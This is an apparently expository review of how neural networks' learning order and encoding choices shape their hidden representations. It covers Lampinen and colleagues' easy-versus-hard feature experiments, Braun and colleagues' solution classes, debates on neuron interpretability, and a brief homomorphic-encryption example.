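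Biderman and colleagues are cautious about the idea that networks learn simple things first, because researchers use "simple" in different senses. Some find that networks learn averages before correlations, and correlations before more complex statistics. Others find that networks learn functions that vary slowly across their inputs before functions that vary quickly, and neither result follows from the other. Researchers who retrained a system that predicts protein shapes found that its predictions early in training looked like flattened versions of the final ones, as if only the first principal components had been kept. This looks very much like learning one mode at a time, but Biderman and colleagues say it is unclear which existing theory explains it, if any does.

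They also suggest that networks may have no preference for simplicity. Training might favour the most common patterns, which in natural data might happen to be simple. Rogers and McClelland's experiment with made-up items rules out a version of this idea based only on the frequency of individual properties, since all the properties were equally frequent and the network still learned the coherent ones first. But properties that always occur together form a combination that recurs more often than any chance combination, so a version based on the frequency of combinations could still be right.

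## How does the order of learning shape what a trained network represents most strongly?

In the four-item linear network, the animal–plant contrast separates the items first and ends up the largest, accounting for 46 percent of the final spread among the hidden patterns, compared with 27 percent for each of the two finer contrasts. This doesn't show that learning a contrast early makes it larger, because its singular value determines both when the network learns it and how strong it becomes. A better test would use features that matter equally for the network's answers but that it learns at different times.

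In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a trained network can output two features equally well while representing one of them far more strongly.

### One easy feature and one hard one

In the basic experiment, each example was a list of 32 values, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was one of these values. The hard feature was the parity of four others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining values were random, and the network had to learn to ignore them. Each feature was 1 in half of the examples, and the two were statistically independent.

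The network had four hidden layers and one output unit for each feature. Each output unit took a weighted sum of the activities in the last hidden layer, so the two features, once computed, played equivalent roles in the network's behaviour. After training on 4,096 examples, its outputs were correct for both features on every input in a separate test set.

The last hidden layer represented the two features much less equally. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), who discuss the experiment further in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of that layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5 percent. In the main runs, four inputs each carried a copy of the easy feature, to match the number of inputs needed for the hard one, but the gap was only slightly smaller with a single copy.

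### What "variance explained" measures

Let φ be the hidden pattern for an input, after subtracting the average pattern over all inputs, and let f be the value of the feature, also with its average subtracted. Linear regression finds the weights W that best predict every hidden unit's activity from f alone. The variance explained by the feature is then

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ − Wf‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

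The denominator is the total variance of the hidden patterns, and the numerator is the variance left unexplained by the prediction. Lampinen and colleagues fitted the weights on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another.

The best prediction from a feature with two values is the average pattern of the inputs that share a value. In the invented example of the canary, robin, oak and pine, knowing whether an item is a bird explains 96 percent of the variance at the end of training, while a feature true of only the canary and the oak would explain 2 percent.

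A linear probe reverses this regression by predicting the feature from the hidden activity. It can predict a feature perfectly even if that feature explains very little of the variance. If a share p of the inputs have the feature, and D is the distance between the average patterns with and without it, the feature contributes p(1 − p)D² to the total variance. So if two features are equally common and one contributes ten times as much variance, its distance is only about 3.2 times as large. Output weights about three times as large can compensate for the smaller distance, as long as other variation doesn't interfere.

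### The easy feature keeps growing

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. Even before training, a linear classifier could recover it from the last hidden layer with at least 98 percent accuracy. Learning the hard feature then made the easy one more dominant. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially quickly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

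Some growth is expected because cross-entropy, the training loss, keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to correct answers. This doesn't explain why the growth sped up when it did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest some cooperative pressure between the features, but they don't derive it.

One clue comes from a network in which the units that eventually carried the most information about the hard feature had also carried the most about the easy feature early on. As these units began to respond to the hard feature, their response to the easy one grew too. Many units also came to respond more strongly to irrelevant inputs. Perhaps the weights that grew to carry the hard feature also amplified whatever else those units carried.

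### Learned first, or harder to encode?

The easy feature could dominate because the network learned it first or because it is simple. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature and added the other only after the networks had mastered the first.

Training networks on the easy feature first made little difference, since they learn it first anyway. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in how strongly they represented the two features, so the order of learning matters. But they still came to represent the easy feature more strongly soon after they began to learn it.

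The remaining gap is related to the number of ways a network can encode a nonlinear feature. Exclusive or, the parity of two inputs, is the simplest example. One network might use one hidden unit for "at least one input is on" and another for "both are on", then subtract the second from the first. Another network might use one unit for "only the first is on" and another for "only the second is on", then add them.

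| Inputs | Hidden pattern with "at least one" and "both" | Hidden pattern with "only first" and "only second" | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First on | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second on | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both on | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both pairs of units serve only to compute exclusive or, but its value explains just a third of the variance in each. The rest comes from differences between inputs that have the same answer. The two encodings also discard different information, since the first can't distinguish which input is on and the second can't distinguish "neither" from "both". No transformation can therefore turn one into the other without error. A feature that copies one input doesn't have this problem, because a linear transformation can convert any natural encoding of it into any other.

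Lampinen and colleagues allowed for these alternatives by giving each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs its own label, then measuring how much variance the labels explained together. Any function of those four inputs is linear in the labels, so this total includes the variance due to any intermediate step that uses only those inputs.

| Training | Easy feature compared with the hard feature's value | Easy feature compared with all 16 patterns |
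|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far ahead | Still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Ahead by less | No gap, or slightly behind |

The gap disappeared only when the researchers both changed the training order and counted all the patterns, so it seems to come from learning order and the variety of possible encodings together. But counting all the patterns favors the hard feature, because the 16 labels can explain any variation linked to the four inputs, whether or not it helps to compute parity. Even in an untrained network, these labels explained more variance than the easy feature.

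Networks that learned the same two features in different orders behaved alike but had different hidden representations. This effect of training order is by itself evidence of path dependence, meaning the final network depends on the course of its training.

How strongly a network represents a feature also depends partly on what else it has to learn. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at a time, adding easy features reduced the variance explained by hard ones, while adding hard features tended to increase the variance explained by easier ones.

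### Common features and early answers

Frequency has a similar effect. In another experiment, networks learned two easy features and two hard ones. In each pair, one feature appeared in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks' outputs were correct for all four features, but the rarer feature in each pair explained less of the variance in the networks' representations than the more common one.

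Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features effectively receive more weight updates, so networks learn them earlier. Part of the difference in variance explained also comes from how it is calculated. The variance a feature explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that have the feature. This factor is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. Even if the hidden layer separated inputs with and without each feature by the same distance, the rare feature would explain only 36 percent as much variance.

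*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. The more often the two terms of a fact occurred together in the training text, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly. This held throughout training, so the model's overall capability doesn't fully explain it.

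When a transformer gives several answers in sequence, their order also influences how strongly it represents each feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained 128 transformers to report eight features of a string of letters, in a different random order each time. Features reported earlier generally explained more of the variance in the representations just before the output. Simple features, such as whether the string contained an exact sequence of letters, also explained more variance than complex ones.

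### When the easiest feature does not dominate

The results for more complicated tasks differed between parts of the network. An encoder–decoder transformer processes the whole input in its encoder and then produces the answers one at a time in its decoder. The image classifiers had a pooling layer, which combines information from across the image, followed by a small classifier.

| Network and task | Where measured | What explained the most variance |
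|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strings of nested brackets | End of encoder | Maximum depth of nesting |
| | Just before output | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, simple English sentences | End of encoder | Sentence structure |
| | Just before output | Which nouns filled particular roles |
| Convolutional network, one object | Pooling layer | Colour |
| ResNet, one object | Pooling layer | Shape |

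The bracket results match the basic experiment near the output, where the simplest feature dominated, but not in the encoder. For the sentences, the number of possible answers seems to affect how strongly each feature is represented. Just before the output, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because each possible noun had its own output unit.

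The ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, is the clearest exception to the idea that a network represents most strongly what it learns first. Like the ordinary convolutional network, it learned colour first and shape last. Colour briefly explained the most variance in its pooling layer, but shape soon explained more.

Skip connections can't be the whole explanation. When Lampinen and colleagues added two other objects to each image and reduced the possible answers to two per feature, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In follow-up experiments, the extra objects seemed to contribute more to this reversal than the smaller number of answers. Basic networks also still favoured the easy feature when given skip connections.

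The choice of optimiser can also reverse the result. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, networks trained with every optimiser tested represented the easy feature more strongly. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard feature was between 90 and 95 percent. In the letter-string transformers, dropout made little difference.

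Other choices changed only the size of the gap. It was larger in deeper networks and in networks with smaller starting weights, while the width of the layers hardly mattered. Smaller starting weights also make the stages of learning more distinct in linear networks, but these experiments don't establish that the two effects have the same cause.

### What principal components leave out

Principal component analysis orders directions by variance, so the easy feature comes first. In the basic network, the first two components separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one. Someone looking at a plot of these components could reasonably conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

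The hard feature appeared in the third component and moved down one place with each easy feature that Lampinen and colleagues added to the task, reaching the sixth component when there were four easy features. A plot of two or three components would not have shown it in most of these networks. t-SNE, a plotting method that prioritises keeping close neighbours together, showed the hard feature more clearly at first, but it too became difficult to read with four easy features.

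The same problem affects attempts to simplify a network. When the researchers kept only the first two components of the hidden layer, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. It took at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

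Regression can be just as misleading. A researcher who guessed that the network represented only the easy feature could explain over half of the variance in its last hidden layer. Adding the hard feature would raise the explained variance by about five percentage points, so that feature might look minor even though it accounts for half of what the network does.

### Two tasks that look like one

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares networks by correlating their tables of distances between representations of the same inputs. Squared distances add up across independent directions, so in an idealised case where only two features vary, a feature with ten times the variance of the other largely determines the table.

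| How two inputs differ | Distance in a network that does both tasks | Distance in an easy-only network | Distance in a hard-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 3.32 | 1 | 1 |

The distances in the two-task network correlate at 0.998 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.45 with those in the hard-only network. If the two-task network represented both features equally strongly, both correlations would be 0.5.

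Real networks gave similar results. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each combination of tasks. The representations in networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those in networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from those in networks trained only on the hard one. The problem remained when they measured similarity by the angle between patterns, which variance affects less directly.

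Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look very similar to one another, probably partly because they used different encodings. The two exclusive-or solutions shown earlier give identical answers, but their distance tables have a correlation of −0.79. In some comparisons, networks trained on several hard tasks were more similar to networks that computed easy features of the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

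When neuroscientists compare networks with brains, they often use the similarity between two people's brain activity as a "noise ceiling", an estimate of how well any model could be expected to match the data. Lampinen and colleagues argue in their later paper that the differences between people may not be only noise. People could compute the same thing in incompatible ways, so a model might reach the ceiling by matching only the easier features that everyone represents alike.

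### Changing the representation

We can also test what a representation does by altering it. Lampinen and colleagues took the average hidden pattern for inputs with a feature and subtracted the average for inputs without it. They then altered hidden patterns by adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference. Researchers use the same technique to steer language models.

Moving the hidden patterns along the easy direction could reverse every answer about the easy feature without changing any about the hard one. Moving them along the hard direction could likewise reverse every answer about the hard feature without changing any about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature's 5 percent of the variance was therefore enough to control its output.

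But the hard feature needed a much smaller change, as we would expect if its two average patterns are closer together. The same amount of steering can therefore affect features very differently, and a disturbance too small to affect an easy feature might change a hard one.

Interventions still tend to overlook weak features, because researchers usually have to choose what to alter. If they find candidates with principal components or clustering, they will mostly test strong features. A successful test shows that a strong feature affects the output, but it doesn't rule out effects from other features. A large enough change to one feature can even hide another feature's normal contribution to the output.

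The difference in strength also affects later learning. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layer of a finished network, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly on the easy one as both became more reliable. A network built on top of another can therefore be biased toward one feature even if that bias did not show in the first network's outputs.

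### Evidence from larger models

The original networks were small, and their features were artificial. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Thomas Fel and others on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That work found that simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more for the networks' decisions. Later studies of larger models have tested separate parts of the argument but haven't repeated the comparison between an easy feature and an equally useful hard one.

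In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) applied essentially the same measure to six large image models. They created scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. In one model, DINOv3-B/16, linear probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the hidden patterns. In an untrained copy of the model, the positions explained 2 percent.

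Twelve numbers can't explain all the variance of a representation that extends in many directions. For one style of scene, Kutluozen and colleagues calculated that twelve numbers could explain at most 61 percent of the variance, and the positions explained 21 percent. In larger versions of DINOv3, probes were more accurate but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance, which confirms that ease of decoding and variance explained can diverge at scale. This isn't evidence about the order of learning, and DINOv3 was never trained to report positions.

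Language models provide an even more extreme example, with a different cause. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single principal component can account for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in a model's middle layers. This component comes from massive activations, which are very large values that a few units take at certain positions in the text. These values are often much the same regardless of what the text says.

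This makes variance explained a poor measure of how well a sparse autoencoder has captured a model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders reproduced 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. Lampinen and colleagues had warned that autoencoders would miss weakly represented features, because their training penalises errors in proportion to variance. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the first component before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. This helps with massive activations but wouldn't correct for differences in strength across many features.

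In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran an experiment on GPT-2 similar to Lampinen and colleagues' simplification experiment. In the layers he studied, eight of the 768 directions held about 95 percent of the variance. Keeping only those eight raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 47 to 3,441. Massive activations may account for much of this concentration of variance, since Delisle and Tan found that one component dominates GPT-2's middle layer as well.

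In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) give the most direct evidence of path dependence in language models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people, one after another, with each person's name replaced by an invented one. When they averaged the hidden activations for the names in each set, the averages lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for names the probe hadn't been trained on.

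The model retained some of this information after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes a model to remove differences that don't interfere with its task. Many unnecessary distinctions between strings also survived in van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks.

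However, these traces were weak. A plane chosen to show the six averages as clearly as possible captured only 1.13 percent of the variance in the model's activity. The experiment also measured only whether the order of learning left a record, not whether earlier facts ended up with stronger representations.

### Is "bias" the right word?

The task doesn't require a network to represent equally useful features equally strongly, though calling these differences a bias suggests that it should. The network in the basic experiment got every answer right, and its easy and hard features required different computations. Lampinen and colleagues treat the features as equivalent only after the network has computed them, and accept that someone could reasonably choose a different point.

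The differences in how strongly features are represented also have practical effects, for example on how much steering each feature needs and which one a later classifier uses. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) sympathise with the objection to the word "bias", but reply that whatever we call the representation, it biases what researchers conclude. That seems the more defensible use of the term. Researchers go wrong when they assume that the share of variance a feature explains measures how much it contributes to behaviour.

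They also worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features easiest to detect. This would be especially misleading if those features were also the simplest to understand, because researchers could then think that networks and brains are simpler than they are.

An analysis that ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would mostly measure irrelevant variation. The basic network has 64 units in its last hidden layer but only two outputs, so at most two directions in that layer can affect its answers. Training the hard feature first and listing every pattern of its inputs closed the gap in this network, but both steps require knowing in advance which features the network computes, so they aren't a general solution.

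## Can a network's function be read from its hidden representations?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still arrange the inputs quite differently in their hidden layers. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the outputs depend on the input weights W₁ and the output weights W₂ only through their product, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes each hidden pattern h to Qh but leaves every output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

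Suppose a network has two hidden units and two outputs. The movement output is 1 for things that move and −1 for things that don't. The fly–swim output is 1 for things that fly, −1 for things that swim, and 0 for things that do neither. In the original network, each output copies a different hidden unit. In a rescaled version, Q halves the activity of the movement unit and doubles that of the fly–swim unit, and output weights of 2 and 0.5 keep the outputs the same.

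| Item | Hidden pattern, original network | Hidden pattern, rescaled network | Outputs of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Salmon | (1, −1) | (0.5, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Oak | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The canary is 2.24 from the oak in both networks, but its distance from the salmon is 2 in the original network and 4 in the rescaled one. Judging by distance alone, we would group the canary with the salmon in the original network and with the oak in the rescaled one, although the two networks give identical answers.

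If Q only rotates or reflects the hidden patterns, the distances between them stay the same. Other transformations generally change those distances. Conversely, networks with the same hidden patterns can compute different functions, because changing only W₂ changes the network's function but not its hidden patterns.

### All the solutions to one task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. Their result holds for any training data, provided the hidden layer is wide enough not to limit what the network can compute.

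Transformations by Q produce many of these solutions but not all, because a task may not use everything in the input. Some input directions vary across the training examples without helping to predict the targets, and others never occur in training. The input weights can carry irrelevant directions into the hidden layer if the output weights ignore them or cancel them out, so the hidden layer can hold information that never affects the network's output.

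Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution by what the weights minimise besides the training error. The size of a table here is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Possible similarities between hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost any |
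| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity on the training inputs plus size of W₂ | Only one table |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Only one table |

A representation is called task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity table, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on which of the possible weights the network happens to have.

One example shows how much freedom a task-agnostic representation has. It uses a network with 16 hidden units and 16 items from a hierarchy (a pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). The network has a least-squares solution whose hidden activities, drawn as a 16-by-16 picture, form an elephant. With this solution, the network still performs the task, but the similarities between the items' hidden activities reflect the structure of the picture rather than the hierarchy.

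Keeping the weights small removes this freedom because each mode's strengths in the two layers, c and d, must multiply to its singular value s, and c² + d² is smallest when both equal √s. For a singular value of 1, strengths of 1 and 1 give a sum of squares of 2, while 2 and 0.5 give 4.25. Once the weights are as small as possible, the hidden patterns can still rotate or reflect, but the distances between them can't change.

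The two minimum-norm classes coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, as when each item has its own input unit. Otherwise they can differ considerably. For example, two inputs of equal length might have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means that two patterns point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. If their targets are also equally long but have a similarity of 0, the formulas of Braun and colleagues give a hidden similarity of 0 for the minimum representation-norm solution and 0.5 for the minimum weight-norm solution. Both representations are task-specific, but the second also reflects how similar the inputs are.

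### Decoding and comparing hidden layers

Braun and colleagues also tested how these differences affect common methods of analysis. They made small random changes to a network's weights and returned it to a solution after each one. The hidden representation drifted while the training outputs stayed correct. The task had only six inputs, two outputs and four examples, and they present the simulations as illustrations.

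One common method predicts one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression, and researchers often take a good prediction as a sign that the two networks process information in similar ways. In these simulations, the accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic representations predicted others well because they retained both relevant and irrelevant input directions. Task-specific representations had discarded the irrelevant directions, so they couldn't predict the task-agnostic ones.

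RSA had a related problem, because the correlation between two networks' similarity tables varied unpredictably when one of the representations was task-agnostic, even if the networks computed the same function. The correlation was constant when both representations were task-specific, but it was still below 1 between a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution to the same task. A correlation below 1 therefore doesn't establish that two networks compute different functions.

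They then trained a linear decoder to produce the targets from the hidden activity at the start of the walk. The decoder's error grew rapidly as the weights wandered, even though the network's own output weights had adjusted and its answers remained correct. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in several species and brain regions, where the activity associated with a stimulus changes over time while behaviour stays stable. The simulation shows that drift needn't mean anything has been forgotten or relearned, but it doesn't explain why drift occurs in brains.

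### Noise in the weights and noise in the input

Although many representations would work, trained networks and brains often have ones that reflect the task. To find out why, Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that task-specific representations have over the others.

Better performance on new data doesn't single out one hidden representation. The error on a second dataset depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many hidden representations are compatible with the best product. Random noise in the inputs doesn't single one out either, because it passes through both layers before reaching the output and so affects the original and rescaled networks in the example equally. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, but these include representations as arbitrary as the elephant.

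Noise in the weights is different because each layer magnifies errors in the other. An error in an output weight does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage when the output weights are large. If every weight in the example is off by a small independent amount with variance σ², and each item has its own input unit, the expected squared output error over the three items is:

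| Source of error | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the output weights | 10σ² | 17.5σ² |
| Noise in the input weights | 6σ² | 12.75σ² |
| Total | 16σ² | 30.25σ² |

(This leaves out the tiny error that arises when noise in one layer multiplies noise in the other.)

Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest expected error when the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled. A system with unreliable connections therefore does best with a task-specific representation. This could help to explain why different systems converge on such representations, since synapses in brains are noisy and many training methods for artificial networks favour small weights.

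Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the observed agreement may arise because every system represents the easiest features strongly. Those features then dominate the comparison, whether or not they matter most to what each system does. The researchers also consider it possible that real constraints on learning and efficient computation lead systems to similar representations. A high similarity score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

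### The same freedom in nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues altered a trained one. It was a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits from small initial weights. Its hidden representations were task-specific, and the similarities between them followed the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images, drawn as a picture, resembled two elephants. The network still gave each image in the training set the same label as before.

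That test preserved the labels but not necessarily the exact outputs. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks from eight random initializations and applied four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training images.

| Change | Effect on hidden activity for training images | Noise that then does more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the same positive number | Larger activity | Noise in the weights |
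| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | Extra activity that nothing uses | Noise in the weights |
| Duplicate units and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | The same activity, repeated | Noise in the weights, though less than for the other additions |
| Alter incoming weights in input directions that never occur in training | None | Noise in the inputs |

The results agree with the linear theory. Unused units have no effect while their outgoing weights are exactly zero, but a little noise in those weights lets their irrelevant activity reach the output. With almost no noise, none of the changes made the networks worse on test images. So in nonlinear networks too, good test accuracy is no evidence that the hidden layer reflects the task.

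### Why training often finds a task-specific solution

The theory of solution classes describes which solutions exist, but not which ones training reaches. The learning equations partly explain which ones it does reach. Under these equations, d² − c² stays constant for each mode, so if all the weights start close to zero, the strengths c and d finish almost equal, as the minimum weight-norm solution requires.

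When trained from small, balanced weights, the four-item network ends with distances of 1.65 from canary to oak and 1.41 from canary to salmon. The property table determines these values, and any other run from tiny weights would approach them too. A differentiated hidden layer is therefore often good evidence about the task, even though countless other hidden layers would have worked equally well. Penalties that keep the weights small during training also push networks toward representations determined by the task.

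The inference fails when the weights start large or unbalanced enough for the network to learn in the lazy regime. The result for gradient descent also may not carry over to Adam, which doesn't keep d² − c² constant.

Correlated inputs cause a subtler error in interpreting hidden representations. Even if a network starts with tiny weights and reaches the minimum weight-norm solution, two items may have similar hidden patterns mainly because their inputs are similar. Comparing the hidden similarities with those of the inputs and the targets can help separate the influence of the inputs from that of the targets.

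Where practical, researchers can check where the structure in a similarity table comes from by retraining the network several times from different random weights. If the tables differ between runs, as they did for Saxe and colleagues' networks with large starting weights, at least some of the structure in each table comes from the starting weights. If the tables are similar, their structure probably comes from the data or the architecture, but the similarity doesn't show which features affect the output.

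### What does a single unit mean?

Even when the training data fix all the distances in a linear network, they don't fix what each unit does. Rotating the original network's hidden patterns by 45 degrees, and reflecting them, gives these activities:

| Item | Units before rotation | Units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Salmon | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Oak | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |

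Before the rotation, one unit separates things that move from things that don't, and the other separates flying from swimming. Afterwards, one looks like a canary detector and the other like a salmon detector. With the output weights adjusted to match, the two versions have the same outputs, distances between hidden representations and total squared weights, so the task gives no reason to prefer one description of the units over the other.

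A nonlinear activation function usually breaks this equivalence because it acts on each unit separately. If we pass the activities in the table through ReLUs, the distance between the canary and the salmon is 1 before the rotation and 2 after it. Most rotations of a ReLU layer's activity therefore change what the network can compute next. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive numbers makes no difference, but neither turns a movement unit into a canary unit.

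This gives individual nonlinear units a special status, but people may still be unable to interpret them, because a unit might respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", citing a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. This view helped make sparse autoencoders popular.

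### Are neurons clean after all?

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of Inception v1 on ordinary problems with its architecture and on weak tools for studying neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100 percent were after the architecture was improved, with the same model size and training data. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

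Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how researchers distinguish one job from two and how many weak activations they include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

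Cammarata observed that in small versions of the image model, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the broad-to-fine order of learning, but it compares networks of different sizes, not stages of training.

The other observation does concern training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model, "iy" and "do it yourself" might look like an arbitrary mixture, but someone who had followed the neuron through training would see how each step led to the next. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise this way, though a few well-chosen histories can't establish how common this is.

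A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran more systematic tests on a larger Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its feedforward neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of those neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Using descriptions of individual neurons written by AI agents, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. Predicting activity token by token was harder. Substituting the predicted activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron. The study also found some individual neurons with unrelated roles.

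Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons give descriptions of a model as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. This matters because sparsity was one of the main reasons for training autoencoders.

### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes, whereas most earlier studies labelled a neuron by the inputs that activate it. A feedforward neuron in a transformer multiplies its activity by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output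 the word "John", which is part of both answers.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

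The 1 percent figure measures something narrower than whether each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without ever contributing both together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the older view this way, saying that a neuron's activation contributes to several features and that the context determines which ones. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as a single meaning, such as whether "John" has one meaning when it names two people.

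A larger model can have clearer neurons and still be harder to follow from input to answer, because it uses more of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

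The critics quoted by *Media Monitor* make similar points more bluntly. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. "Hunch" seems too harsh now that the companion study and Shone and Dunlap's tests have appeared. Hilton's complaint still holds, because a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain how the neurons work together.

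The findings also apply only to neurons that have their own activation function. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the feedforward neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. The residual stream has no activation function on each coordinate, so it is closer to the linear hidden layer in the example. There is therefore less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

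### Computing with encrypted representations

In all these examples, someone who knew the right transformation could read the hidden layer fairly easily. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute without any such readable format. This encryption lets a system calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted answer, without decrypting anything on the way.

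A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows the principle with whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), we add a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it. To decrypt the result, we divide it by 101. The bit is 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd.

| | Encrypted number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
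|---|---|---|---|
| A | 714 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 407 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 509 | 4 | 0 |
| A + B | 1,121 | 10 | 0 |
| A + C | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |

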